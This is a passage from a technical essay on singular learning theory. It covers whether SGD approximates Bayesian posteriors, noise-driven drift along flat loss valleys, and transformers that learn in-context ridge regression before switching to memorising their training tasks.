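One of his two examples is a network that learns modular addition. A different approximation, mean-field theory, predicts its free energy, and experiments confirm the prediction. In this theory, each neuron's weights behave like random draws from a fixed distribution, and the leading term of the free energy depends on an integral over that distribution rather than on a single singular point.

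The other example, which he considers especially damaging, is the factorisation of a matrix into two narrower ones. Here the exact Bayesian answer is available for comparison, and it depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of a set of independent directions. The singular learning formula gives a useful answer if some singular values are exactly zero, the others are well above zero, and n is much larger than the inverse square of the smallest nonzero one. In trained networks, most of the singular values fall off gradually, roughly as i^(−α) with α between 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.4, the thousandth value is still 6% of the first and the next is only 0.04% smaller, so there is no natural cutoff below which to treat values as zero. Vaintrob reports that treating the small values as zero gets even the scaling of the free energy with n wrong,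 though he leaves out much of the mathematics.

The best reply is that worst-case results do not determine what happens in practice. Vaintrob himself grants that in many complex systems, modest numbers of samples suffice even though the theoretical guarantees require exponentially many. Murfet, who worked on the autoencoder experiment, takes a similar view in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. He says the unknown lower-order terms could have prevented the predicted transitions even in toy systems, so it was reasonable to doubt the transitions before anyone had looked. He also says it remains unclear whether they matter in very large models, and that the step from Bayesian transitions to SGD has no rigorous justification.

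In the toy autoencoder, the posterior jumps at a few hundred examples, about 36 per parameter, in the direction that the formula predicts. The crossover can therefore be visible without an enormous sample, which answers part of the objection.

But this case barely tests either of Vaintrob's reasons. With eighteen parameters, the network is not high-dimensional. Its singularities are also exact, because rotating the arrows changes nothing and a ReLU that is switched off outputs exactly zero. The network has none of the nearly flat directions that cause trouble in the matrix example, and simply counting fixed parameters gives the right λ for both the pentagon and the hexagon.

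One can defend measuring λ without defending the limit. In the valley w⁴ + δw², an estimate near 1/4 correctly describes how the volume shrinks at the tolerances a learner with 1,000 examples can resolve. Vaintrob agrees that such estimates are informative, and counts several experiments that use them among the field's good results. But he argues that they are measurements at a particular scale, and can't be put into λ log n to extrapolate to other sample sizes. Estimating λ at several temperatures would show whether it settles to a constant, and he says that in the regimes of interest it does not. Repeating the full comparison of pentagon and hexagon in a larger network would be a more direct test, but it would be difficult, because the sampler already got stuck with 18 parameters and 4,000 examples.

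## Noisy gradient descent on a flat valley of equal loss

In the toy autoencoder, training did not end at the solution that the posterior favoured. The tie-break prediction is also about posteriors, so it gives no direct reason to expect SGD to find solutions with a low learning coefficient. If trained networks do settle on such solutions, something in the training process must push them there, and the usual candidate is the noise in SGD. In a valley where the loss is equally low everywhere, the average gradient does not move the network along the valley, but the noise may still carry it more one way than the other.

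Researchers disagree about how much of the Bayesian theory applies to SGD. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the theory's link to stages in SGD training conjectural. *Math for AI safety* (2026) argues that SGD is closer to Bayesian learning than it appears, because Khan and Rue derived SGD and many other training methods as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule.

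### Three gaps between Bayes and SGD

Training for longer does not have the same effect as increasing the sample size n. More steps on a fixed dataset do not change the posterior, and can only bring the network closer to the distribution SGD settles into. In the simplest approximations, that distribution is proportional to exp(−loss/T), where the temperature T is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The loss is multiplied by 1/T in this distribution and by n in the posterior, so lowering the learning rate can imitate a larger n.

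SGD also differs from a sampler such as SGLD in its noise. SGLD adds Gaussian noise of the same strength in every direction and at every point. The noise in SGD comes from differences between the examples in each batch, so it depends on where the network is and on which parameters those examples affect. If a network trained with squared error fits every training example exactly, every example's gradient is zero, and SGD stops at that point of the valley, whatever the value of λ there.

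Finally, a region's posterior probability depends on how its free energy compares with that of every other region of parameter space, however distant, while a training run depends only on the gradients at the points it passes through. A solution with much lower free energy may therefore have no effect on the run. The hexagon may be an example, since no run reached it from the pentagon.

Researchers often work around these gaps by treating the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as one region of a Bayesian model, as *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes. They can then measure λ at any stage of training, but this does not explain why SGD went to a particular neighbourhood.

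### Earlier arguments that SGD samples from a posterior

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, started from the fact that SGD with a constant learning rate never comes to rest. It approaches a minimum and then bounces around it. They modelled the bouncing as a random walk on a spring, which settles into a Gaussian distribution. Near a well-behaved minimum the posterior is Gaussian too, so one can choose the learning rate that brings the two closest together:

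η\* = 2 · (batch size / n) · (d / total noise variance),

where d is the number of parameters and the total adds up the variance of a single example's gradient over all of them. With batches of 32, 10,000 examples and an average variance of 1 per parameter, the best learning rate is 0.0064. Doubling the dataset halves it. In linear and logistic regression, the match with the posterior was close.

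The derivation assumes that the noise is Gaussian, has the same covariance throughout the region and acts in every direction. It also assumes that the loss is a quadratic bowl that curves upwards in every direction. A flat valley violates this last assumption because the loss doesn't curve along it. Nothing pulls the network back when it moves along the valley, so the Gaussian distribution over its weights would need infinite variance in that direction. The argument therefore fails in the directions that make a model singular. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* also treats SGD as sampling from a posterior at some temperature, assuming that the noise covariance varies only slowly.

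Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proposed that the noise from small batches drives networks towards minima with high Bayesian evidence, or equivalently low free energy. They trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 handwritten digits. Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size, and the best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, as expected if their ratio sets the temperature. But Smith and Le estimated the evidence from ordinary curvature, and they conceded that minibatch noise varies with direction and with the parameters.

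These arguments compare distributions over parameters, but Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared distributions over functions in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a network a million times on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, starting from new random weights each time. They recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images, and counted two networks as the same function if all 100 labels agreed. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible labellings. For the Bayesian distribution, they drew a million labellings from a Gaussian process, which describes the network in the limit of infinite width.

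The two samples had 913 labellings in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian sample. The probabilities of these labellings under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the network's architecture, rather than SGD, is the main source of its preference for functions that generalise.

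This result is less informative about λ than it looks. The researchers also found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so much of the agreement over hundreds of labellings reflects agreement about which of the 100 images are hard. They stopped each main run as soon as the network made no training errors, which left no time for a slow drift along a valley. Finally, λ depends on the region of parameter space that a network occupies, and agreement over functions does not guarantee agreement over parameters, because two networks that produce the same labels may have very different weights.

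### A valley with two learning coefficients

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, analyses what noise does to a network that is already in a valley of minimal loss. He models training by the equation

dx = −β ∇V(x) dt + √2 dB,

where V is the training loss above its minimum, 1/β is the learning rate, and dB is Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction. As β grows, the walls of the valley become so steep that the network can hardly leave the bottom, and the question is how it moves along it.

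One example with two parameters is V = x₁⁴x₂². This is the excess loss of a linear network that multiplies its input by x₁ twice and by x₂ once, when the true output is zero. The loss is zero on both coordinate axes. The volume calculation for w⁴ and w² gives λ = 1/4 on the axis where x₁ = 0, and λ = 1/2 on the axis where x₂ = 0 (except at the origin, which belongs to both).

Suppose that the network starts on the axis with λ = 1/2, at x₁ = a. The loss across the valley is a⁴x₂², an ordinary parabola. Noise pushes x₂ away from zero and the gradient, −2βa⁴x₂, pulls it back. When β is large this happens very fast compared with any movement of x₁, so x₂ settles into a Gaussian distribution around zero with variance

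1/(2βa⁴).

The parabola is shallower near the origin, so the jitter there is wider. Halving a makes its typical size four times as large.

Now consider the force along the valley. The gradient in the x₁ direction contributes −4βx₁³x₂². That is zero at the exact bottom, but x₂ is almost never exactly zero, and its square is positive on both sides. Replacing x₂² by its average gives

−4βa³ · 1/(2βa⁴) = −2/a.

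The β has cancelled. Steeper walls push harder, but they also confine the jitter to a narrower strip, and the two effects offset each other exactly. The slow movement along the valley is therefore

dx₁ = −(2/x₁) dt + √2 dB.

The drift always points towards the origin and grows without limit near it. On average, the drift lowers x₁² by 4 per unit of time and the noise raises it by 2, so a network that starts at x₁ = 1 reaches the origin after half a unit on average. A unit of time is 1/η² training steps for learning rate η, so with η = 0.01 and noise of the assumed size, this takes about 5,000 steps.

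At the origin the network meets the axis with λ = 1/4, and it stays on that axis. The same calculation gives a drift of −1/(2x₂) there, which is weak enough for the noise to overcome, so the network moves back and forth along the axis and returns to the origin from time to time. It does not leave along the first axis because the drift there, −2/x₁, is too strong for the noise to overcome. Both motions are Bessel processes, which get trapped at zero when their dimension is zero or negative. The dimension is −1 on the first axis and 1/2 on the second.

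The noise pushes the network along the first axis towards the origin, where λ is lower, because the valley gets wider in that direction. The curvature across the valley is 2a⁴, which falls to zero at the origin. Differences in λ don't cause this movement, since λ is 1/2 everywhere on the axis except the origin.

Multiplicity can have the same effect. Let V = x₁²x₂², which is the excess loss of the tiny network w₂w₁x when the true output is zero. Then λ = 1/2 everywhere on both axes, but m = 2 at the origin. The drift is −1/x₁, and the network stops at the origin, where both weights are zero. The drift is only just strong enough to cause this, because it exactly offsets the tendency of the noise to increase x₁². The network reaches the origin eventually, but the average time is infinite.

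### The general theorem and its limits

Larsson extends the analysis to any nonnegative analytic loss. He divides the valley into pieces on which λ and m are constant, and calls one piece more singular than another if it has a lower λ, or the same λ and a higher m. For each piece he proves that, as β grows, the Dirichlet form, which determines a random process, converges to one that describes a diffusion within that piece. The diffusion can leave its piece only by reaching a more singular one or by leaving the part of parameter space under study. This suggests that the network would move through more and more singular pieces and end in the most singular one it can reach without leaving the valley.

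The end point agrees with the tie-break prediction. With noise of this kind, the process has a stationary density proportional to exp(−βV), the same form as a posterior with β in place of n. The weight of each piece scales as β^(−λ) (log β)^(m−1), as in the free energy formula. Larsson adds a way for a single training run to reach this end point by moving along the valley.

He does not prove that the training process converges to this limit, or that the motions on separate pieces can be joined into a single process. His argument for trapping in the general case is heuristic. In the closest earlier work, a 2022 paper, Li and colleagues proved full convergence, but only for smooth valleys that curve upwards in every direction across them. In such a valley λ is the same everywhere (half the number of directions across it), so their result establishes a drift towards lower curvature but does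 not cover valleys where λ changes.

The theorem also requires an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks, and noise that is equal in every direction, which excludes ordinary SGD. It covers only movement within a connected valley of equal loss, so it does not apply to the crossover prediction, where the solutions differ in loss.

Larsson's process uses the empirical loss on a fixed sample, whereas Watanabe's λ comes from the population loss, and Larsson leaves the connection between the two as an open problem. The difference matters when a network can memorise. A memorising solution and a general solution may both have zero training loss, so Larsson's process does not distinguish them by loss, even though their population losses are far apart. If the valley connects them, noise could move a network from one to the other long after it has fitted its training data. This is one possible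 explanation for the drop in λ during delayed generalisation.

### The drift in an image classifier

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab observed a drift of this kind in real networks in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025). They begin with the same two-speed calculation, in which fast jitter in a steep direction produces a slow force along a flat one. Their formula for the force is missing a factor of ½, which does not affect its direction. They then trained Wide ResNets, a type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 photographs from different random starting points, and used an algorithm to find low-loss paths between the resulting minima. The loss along these paths stayed about as low as at the ends, or lower, but the curvature rose sharply in the middle.

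The researchers placed networks at points along such a path and continued training with SGD, projecting every step back onto the path. The networks moved to the flatter ends. They moved faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as one would expect if noise caused the movement. Near the ends, they kept moving even though the loss rose slightly.

So minibatch noise, though irregular, can push a real network towards flatter parameters. But Di Carlo and colleagues measured curvature and did not estimate λ. Without the projection, the networks left the path, so the experiment shows the force along a chosen path but not where free training would end up.

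### SGD as diffusion in a porous medium

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) propose that SGD favours low λ for a different reason, because it gets stuck there. They compare late training to a particle diffusing through a porous material, where the pores are regions of low loss. Under simplifying assumptions, the time the particle takes to cross a region is proportional to the region's volume, ε^λ at tolerance ε, divided by the speed of diffusion and the size of the exits. With ε = 0.01 and all else equal, a region with λ = 2 holds the particle 100 times as long as one with λ = 3.

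In ordinary diffusion, the distance from the starting point grows as the square root of time. Hennick and De Baerdemacker found that late in training it grows more slowly, as t^α with α below 1/2. They write the exponent as

α = d_s/(2λ),

where d_s, the spectral dimension, describes how quickly SGD explores the volume open to it. Their theory implies that d_s is at most λ. It also implies that, within a region of constant λ, SGD settles into a tempered version of the posterior, which means one with its probabilities raised to some power.

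They tested the power law by further training pretrained models. Three small language models had exponents between 0.32 and 0.49. One of them, TinyStories-1M, had an estimated λ of 32 and a d_s of 21.4. Two image classifiers, ResNet18 and ResNet34, had λ near 73 but d_s near 0.6, which gives an exponent of 0.004. The power law fitted the distances closely, with r² of 0.98 or more.

The researchers calculated d_s by multiplying the measured exponent α by 2λ, so d_s is at most λ whenever α is at most 1/2, regardless of the value of λ. These figures therefore do not test the role of λ. They do confirm that the networks moved more slowly than in ordinary diffusion. With an exponent of 0.004, the networks hardly moved, since ten times as many steps would take a network only about 1% further. That is unsurprising for the classifiers, whose final training phase lasted 2,000 steps at a learning rate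 of 0.00001.

To compare SGD with the posterior directly, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained 500 copies of a small ReLU network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, grouped the solutions into clusters, and sampled the posterior by SGLD. SGD solutions fell in one cluster more often than posterior samples did. After they tempered the SGD distribution according to their theory, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical, was only 0.009.

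Two choices make this agreement less impressive. The researchers set the tempering's length scale to 0.5 after checking how well different values made the distributions match. They also started the SGLD chains from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest λ, so the test could not reveal a region of high posterior probability that SGD never finds.

The theory's treatment of noise is its weakest step. The derivation replaces the full noise covariance with a single number, as if the noise were equal in every direction. To justify this, the proof lowers the learning rate or raises the batch size until the error is small. But this shrinks the noise in every direction by the same factor, so the differences between directions remain just as large relative to the noise.

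### When the noise cancels along the valley

*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2025) shows how much those differences can matter. Its simplest example is the earlier network with two weights, here written uwx, whose optimal weights form a curve. As with a ReLU unit, multiplying one weight by a positive number and dividing the other by the same number leaves the output unchanged.

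Let g be the derivative of the batch's loss with respect to the product uw. One step of SGD replaces u by u − ηgw and w by w − ηgu. Squaring and subtracting gives

new (u² − w²) = (1 − η²g²) · old (u² − w²).

The terms proportional to g have cancelled for every possible batch, so at any stable learning rate noise can only shrink the difference u² − w², whereas in ordinary diffusion it would push the difference up and down at random. SGD therefore ends up at weights of equal size, u² = w². If η = 0.1 and g² averages 1, the difference falls by about 1% per step and is below 1% of its original size after 500 steps.

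In Ziyin and colleagues' experiments with this network, gradient descent without noise left u² − w² unchanged, SGD drove it to zero, and gradient descent with added Gaussian noise, the kind in Larsson's equation, kept spreading along the curve. When they trained a two-layer ReLU network, the sizes of the layers became approximately equal, while the gradient noise in the two layers balanced exactly, as their general theorem predicts.

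They also solved for the full stationary distribution of SGD in a family of such networks of any depth and width. For the two-weight network, all the probability lies on the lines u² = w², which have zero area in the plane, whereas the posterior has positive density everywhere. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is therefore infinite in both directions, however small the learning rate, as long as there is some noise. This contradicts the claim that SGD samples from a posterior over parameters. It also contradicts Hennick and De Baerdemacker's tempered version of that claim, because tempering cannot confine a smooth distribution to a line.

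An infinite divergence may matter little in practice. Rounding every sample from a posterior to ten decimal places would also make the divergence infinite, with no practical effect. All the points on the curve uw = 1 compute the same function, so SGD can end at one of them more often than the others without changing any prediction. SGD could therefore be far from the posterior over parameters but close to the posterior over functions, and Mingard and colleagues compared the two over functions.

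The distribution over functions is not exactly Bayesian either. Suppose y = x plus noise, where x and the noise both have variance 1, so the best product of the two weights is 1. The exact solution gives a most likely product of about 1 − 3T when T, the learning rate divided by the batch size, is small. At T = 0.01 that is 0.97. Above T = 1/3, both weights shrink to zero and the network learns nothing, even though its expected loss is then twice the minimum. A posterior based on ample data would put almost no probability on that solution. At ordinary learning rates the discrepancy in the function is small, even though the collapse in the parameters is complete.

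On the curve uw = 1, SGD's preference for equal weights selects the flattest points in the valley. The curvature across the valley is proportional to u² + w², which is lowest where the weights are equal. SGD is not selecting for low λ here, because λ is 1/2 at every point on the curve and the tie-break prediction therefore does not favor any point over another.

Training the network that corresponds to Larsson's valley, V = x₁⁴x₂², on labels that are pure noise produces the same kind of noise in that valley. What follows is a rough calculation for small learning rates, not a theorem. On the axis with λ = 1/2, at x₁ = a, the minibatch noise acts almost entirely across the valley. Its variance and the curvature are both proportional to a⁴, so the jitter no longer widens as the network approaches the origin. With label noise of variance 1 and batches of four, the variance of x₂ is η/4 at every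 a. Substituting this variance into the force along the valley gives a drift of −a³ per unit of Larsson's time, compared with −2/a when the noise was equal in every direction.

Minibatch noise causes a drift in the same direction as noise that is equal in every direction, but the drift is weaker. It is half as strong at a = 1, 1/32 as strong at a = 1/2, and 1/512 as strong at a = 1/4. With η = 0.01, moving from a = 1 to a = 1/2 takes about 15,000 steps, and moving on to a = 1/4 takes another 60,000. Minibatch noise therefore pushes this network towards the solution with the lower learning coefficient, but the drift weakens along the way, and a training run of ordinary length may stop well before the network gets there.

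## Transformers that learn a general regression method and then abandon it

The crossover prediction implies that if a general solution is simpler than a memorising one but fits the training distribution slightly less well, the posterior should shift towards the memorising solution given enough data. In 2025, Liam Carroll, Jesse Hoogland, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and Daniel Murfet looked for this shift in transformers as they trained.

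### A regression problem inside every input

In-context learning is a network's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied it with linear regression, and Carroll and colleagues adopted their set-up. A task is a list of eight numbers, w. To build a sequence, the experimenter picks a task, draws 16 random inputs x₁, …, x₁₆ of eight numbers each, and computes a target for each one:

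y_k = w·x_k + noise.

The transformer reads the inputs and targets in order and predicts each y_k from x_k and the earlier pairs. Its loss is the squared error averaged over the 16 predictions. The input doesn't include w, so the network has to infer it.

The experimenter draws a fixed set of M tasks once from a Gaussian distribution. Every training sequence uses one of these tasks with fresh inputs and noise, so the network never sees the same sequence twice. Memorising here means storing the M tasks. Researchers call M the task diversity.

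One way to solve the problem is ridge regression, which assumes that w could be any draw from the Gaussian. If the rows of a matrix X hold the inputs seen so far and y holds their targets, the estimate is

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. This is a least-squares fit with a slight pull towards zero. Nothing in the formula refers to the training tasks, so it works equally well on new ones.

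The other way is the discrete predictor, which assumes that w is one of the M training tasks w₁, …, w_M. It gives each stored task a weight according to how well it fits the examples so far, and averages:

ŵ = Σ p_i w_i, with p_i proportional to exp(−Σ_j (y_j − w_i·x_j)² / 2σ²).

Suppose w is one-dimensional, the stored tasks are 1 and −1, σ² is 0.125, and the network has seen one example, with x = 1 and y = 0.5. That example is about 3,000 times as likely under task 1 as under task −1, so the discrete predictor estimates w as 0.999, while ridge regression estimates 0.444. The discrete predictor is almost exactly right if the sequence came from a training task, but ridge is much closer if the true w was 0.5.

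Both predictors use Bayesian inference over w, given the examples in one sequence. The free energy formula describes a different posterior, the one over the network's parameters.

### Why storing the tasks always lowers the loss

Under squared error, the best possible prediction is the average target given everything in the context. On the training distribution, where w really is one of M tasks, the discrete predictor computes exactly this average. Any other predictor pays an extra loss equal to its mean squared distance from the average, so

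L(ridge) − L(discrete) = E[(ridge prediction − discrete prediction)²].

The right-hand side is positive for every finite M, because the two predictors disagree on some contexts. It shrinks towards zero as M grows and the stored tasks approximate the Gaussian more closely.

The two predictors' outputs differ most early in a sequence. Ridge needs about eight examples to determine eight unknown numbers, while the discrete predictor only needs enough examples to tell M tasks apart. At a noise variance of 0.125, the first example provides about 3 bits of information about w, so three examples are usually enough to identify one of 64 tasks (6 bits), but identifying one of 32,768 (15 bits) takes at least five.

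### What the transformers learned

Carroll and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters once at each of 24 levels of task diversity. The number of tasks, M, took 23 values from 1 to 32,768 in the first 23 runs and was unlimited (M = ∞) in the other. Every run started from the same weights and lasted 150,000 steps, with 1,024 new sequences per step, or about 154 million sequences per run. They used Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each parameter.

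The researchers distinguished the two solutions by measuring the loss on new tasks drawn from the Gaussian. Ridge regression is optimal on these tasks, and the discrete predictor does badly unless M is large.

| Task diversity M | Passing ridge phase | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | None | Discrete predictor |
| 6 and 8 | Partial | Discrete predictor |
| 16 to 128 | Clear | Discrete predictor |
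| 182 and 256 | Partial departure from ridge | Between the two |
| 362 and above | Never leaves ridge | Ridge |

In the middle range, the loss on new tasks fell towards the loss of ridge regression, then rose to that of the discrete predictor. The turning point came later for larger M, at step 2,570 for M = 16, 9,200 for M = 64 and 14,700 for M = 128. At its turning point, a network could solve regression problems it had not been trained on, but it lost this ability with further training on the same distribution.

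Carroll and colleagues also checked that the change showed up on familiar tasks. They recorded each network's 8,192 predictions on 512 sequences from one training task, then used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the predictions varied across all the runs. The second direction separated ridge from the discrete predictor. Networks with low M moved straight to the discrete predictor, those with intermediate M curved towards ridge and then turned away, and those above the threshold went to ridge and stayed. Such plots can show turns even for a random walk, so the researchers trusted these turns only because they happened when the loss on new tasks was lowest.

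Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, had already reported the effect in this regression task, for M from 128 to 2,048, and called it "forgetting". The task diversity threshold, above which a transformer still uses ridge regression at the end of training, varies between experiments. Raventós and colleagues placed it between 16,384 and 32,768 for an eight-layer transformer and near 2,900 for a four-layer one. The threshold therefore depends on the network and the training procedure as well as the task.

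### Three regimes from one formula

Write ΔL for the amount by which ridge's loss exceeds the discrete predictor's, and Δλ for the amount by which the discrete predictor's learning coefficient exceeds ridge's. Ignoring the smaller terms of the free energy, the log-odds in favour of ridge are

Δλ log n − ΔL n.

ΔL is positive at every finite M and falls as M grows. Δλ should rise with M, because a network that stores more tasks must encode more numbers accurately. This gives three regimes.

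When M is small, storing the few tasks is simpler than ridge regression, so Δλ is negative. The accuracy and complexity terms then both favour the discrete predictor, so ridge never has the higher posterior probability.

At intermediate M, Δλ is positive. The posterior gives more weight to ridge until n / log n reaches Δλ/ΔL, and more to the discrete predictor after that. As M grows, Δλ rises and ΔL falls, so the switch comes later.

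At high M, ΔL is tiny and Δλ is large, so the switch requires more data than the training run provides.

If training follows the same tradeoff, networks should go straight to the discrete predictor at low M, pass through ridge at intermediate M, and reach ridge and stay there at high M. The runs showed this pattern. Comparing training to a growing n is also more natural here than with a fixed dataset, because every training step brings new sequences.

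In this task, the predicted crossover ends in memorisation. Ridge generalises to every task and, at intermediate M, is the simpler solution, but its lower λ makes a Bayesian learner prefer it only until the loss term outgrows the complexity term. More data of the same kind therefore makes the learner worse at new tasks. More diverse data helps the general solution, because memorising then lowers the loss by less and is more complex.

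### Measuring the loss and λ

As expected, the gap in loss between the two ideal predictors shrank as M grew, and the trained networks came close to the loss of whichever predictor they imitated.

λ was harder to check. It belongs to a set of parameters in a particular architecture, so the ideal formulas for ridge and the discrete predictor have no λ of their own. Carroll and colleagues estimated it for the fully trained networks, using SGLD with nβ = 30. At high M the estimates settled at the value for M = ∞, which they took as the λ of ridge. At low M the estimates rose with M and passed the ridge value at about the task diversity where the passing ridge phase first appeared.

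This crossing is the best evidence for the explanation because it links a measured complexity to the start of the second regime. However, one side of the comparison relies on low-M networks, whose sampling chains had settled least well. The third regime remains untested. No network above the threshold ended at the discrete predictor, so the researchers could not measure λ for such a network.

To the researchers' surprise, the λ of the discrete solution stopped rising above M = 32, although a network that stores 128 tasks should be more complex than one that stores 32. They suggest that the trained networks may only partly implement the discrete predictor.

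The sampling temperature may be another reason the estimates flatten. A network that always outputs zero has an excess loss of about 8, so with nβ = 30, an estimate above roughly 240 would require samples that predict worse than that network. But 128 tasks of eight numbers each would add 512 to λ if each number contributes the usual 1/2, while 32 tasks would add only 128. On this rough count, the estimates would have to flatten somewhere above M = 32 even if the true λ kept rising. Estimates at a higher nβ could distinguish between the two explanations.

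Estimates of λ during training partly support this. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, λ jumped at about the time the network began to move away from ridge regression, as expected if the network was moving to a more complex solution. For larger intermediate values, the jump was weak or absent, possibly because λ declined late in training in all the runs and hid it.

### The switch comes far too late

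The formula gives the right order of events but, taken literally, the wrong timing. For M = 128, the discrete predictor has nearly always identified the task after four examples, whereas ridge still has about four unknown directions and a squared error of about 4. The fifth to eighth predictions alone therefore add about (4 + 3 + 2 + 1)/16, or 0.6, to ΔL. With Δλ = 512, from the count above, the posterior would switch at about 7,600 sequences, which training reaches within eight steps. The actual turning point was at step 14,700, after 15 million sequences. For the leading terms to favour ridge until then, Δλ would have to exceed 540,000.

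The calculation shows that the switch cannot be predicted from loss and λ alone with n taken as the number of sequences. It does not refute the free energy formula, because the neglected terms could be large in a network of this size. Carroll and colleagues claim only a qualitative resemblance, and propose that training follows a still unknown principle in which loss and λ are the main factors. *Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics* (2026) develops the related idea of an effective complexity that depends on the training algorithm, the resources spent and the region of parameter space that training has reached.

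Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, built a version of the tradeoff that makes numerical predictions. They treat a transformer's output as a weighted average of a memorising and a generalising predictor, with log-odds for memorising of

γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

Here N is the number of training steps and ΔK is the difference in complexity between the two predictors. The researchers measured complexity by compressing the code and data needed to run each predictor, taking the smallest file size, and raising it to a fitted power β. Unlike in Watanabe's formula, the complexity term does not grow with the amount of data, and the evidence for the better-fitting predictor accumulates more slowly than in proportion to N. When the researchers removed this slower accumulation from the model, it predicted memorisation much too early, as the calculation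 above did.

They fitted α, β and γ to a subset of the training checkpoints in each setting, and tested the model on regression, classification and guessing the colours of balls drawn from urns. For regression, the model explained an average of 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions. It also correctly predicted that the time until a network abandons the general solution grows faster than linearly with task diversity.

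Wurgaft and colleagues point out that Carroll and colleagues, whose complexity measure depends on the architecture, could offer only a qualitative analysis. Using file size avoids this limitation, but file size is a property of a program that someone wrote to imitate the predictor, whereas λ is at least measured on the network itself. Fitted constants have to make up for the difference between the program and the network. For instance, the fitted complexity penalty fell as the researchers widened the networks, but the theory doesn't predict by how much. In three classification conditions, they also had to multiply the generalising predictor's file size by five to get a good match.

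### Why ridge survives above the threshold

Since the discrete predictor has the lower loss at every finite M, the formula implies that networks must always eventually switch from ridge to the discrete predictor. But above the threshold, the trained networks never did so. Carroll and colleagues consider four explanations and do not settle on one.

The first is limited capacity. The crossover needs a memorising solution that the network can implement, and at some M the best one available will no longer beat ridge. Carroll and colleagues found slightly lower thresholds in smaller networks, and Raventós and colleagues found higher ones in deeper or wider networks, which supports this explanation. But 256 tasks contain only 2,048 numbers, less than 0.1% of the number of parameters in the main network. The four-layer network of Raventós and colleagues was one-eighth as wide and still moved away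 from ridge at M = 1,024. Storage limits are therefore unlikely to explain a threshold near 300, although the shallower network may have had more trouble with the computation itself.

Some evidence suggests that the threshold isn't a result of stopping training too early. Networks near the threshold turned away from ridge well before training ended. For M = 256, the turn came at step 29,700 of 150,000. Raventós and colleagues also trained their smaller networks for 2 million steps instead of 500,000 and found the same threshold. Below it, the number of steps a network took to get closest to ridge grew roughly as the square root of M. If that trend had continued, a network trained on four times as many tasks would have turned after about twice as many steps, but above M = 1,024 the networks kept approaching ridge until training stopped.

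Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this conclusion. At task diversities of 256 and 512, their networks moved closer to both ridge and the memorising predictor, but the distance to the memorising predictor shrank faster. They infer that such networks would probably abandon ridge after long enough training, though this extrapolates beyond their runs of 100,000 steps. Some of their networks also stopped short of full memorisation, and whether lowering the learning rate over time fixed this depended on details such as warm-up length.

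Networks may also lose the ability to change. The threshold roughly coincides with the late decline in λ, and in a similar model trained on unlimited tasks, many weights collapsed to zero during such a decline. A network that learns ridge regression just before the collapse might be unable to abandon it. The timing suggests this explanation, but Carroll and colleagues did not test it with an intervention.

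The last explanation is that training does not follow the Bayesian posterior here. Raventós and colleagues called the in-context behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because the network does not make the best predictions for its training tasks. Carroll and colleagues argue instead that the training process departs from Bayesian learning, because a Bayesian learner over the network's parameters would eventually have abandoned ridge regression.

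The best evidence for a capacity limit comes from a different task. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, random processes where each state depends only on the one before. The general solution counts which states have followed the current one earlier in the sequence. The memorising solution identifies which of the K chains produced the sequence and recalls that chain's transition probabilities. The general solution lasted longer as K grew, and the researchers estimated from a fit that it would last forever at about K = 7,000. Extrapolating the fraction of chains the network memorised gave a similar figure, about 5,000.

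They traced the limit to the part of the network that turns an identified chain into predictions. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from this part reduced the limit by a factor of ten. If the same holds for regression, the threshold is consistent with the free energy formula, because a memorising solution that the network cannot represent has no posterior probability.

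### A race between two circuits

A competing account explains temporary general solutions by how fast a network learns each solution, without reference to a posterior. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization during in-context learning*, assume that separate circuits memorise and generalise. Each circuit learns from the loss that the other has not yet removed, so the circuit that learns faster slows the other's learning. A general circuit that forms quickly can dominate for a while and later give way to a slower memorising circuit that reaches a lower loss. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also derives the effect of task diversity from the training dynamics. In its equations for gradient descent in infinitely small steps, the loss on new tasks rises during training with 10 tasks and falls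 steadily with 100.

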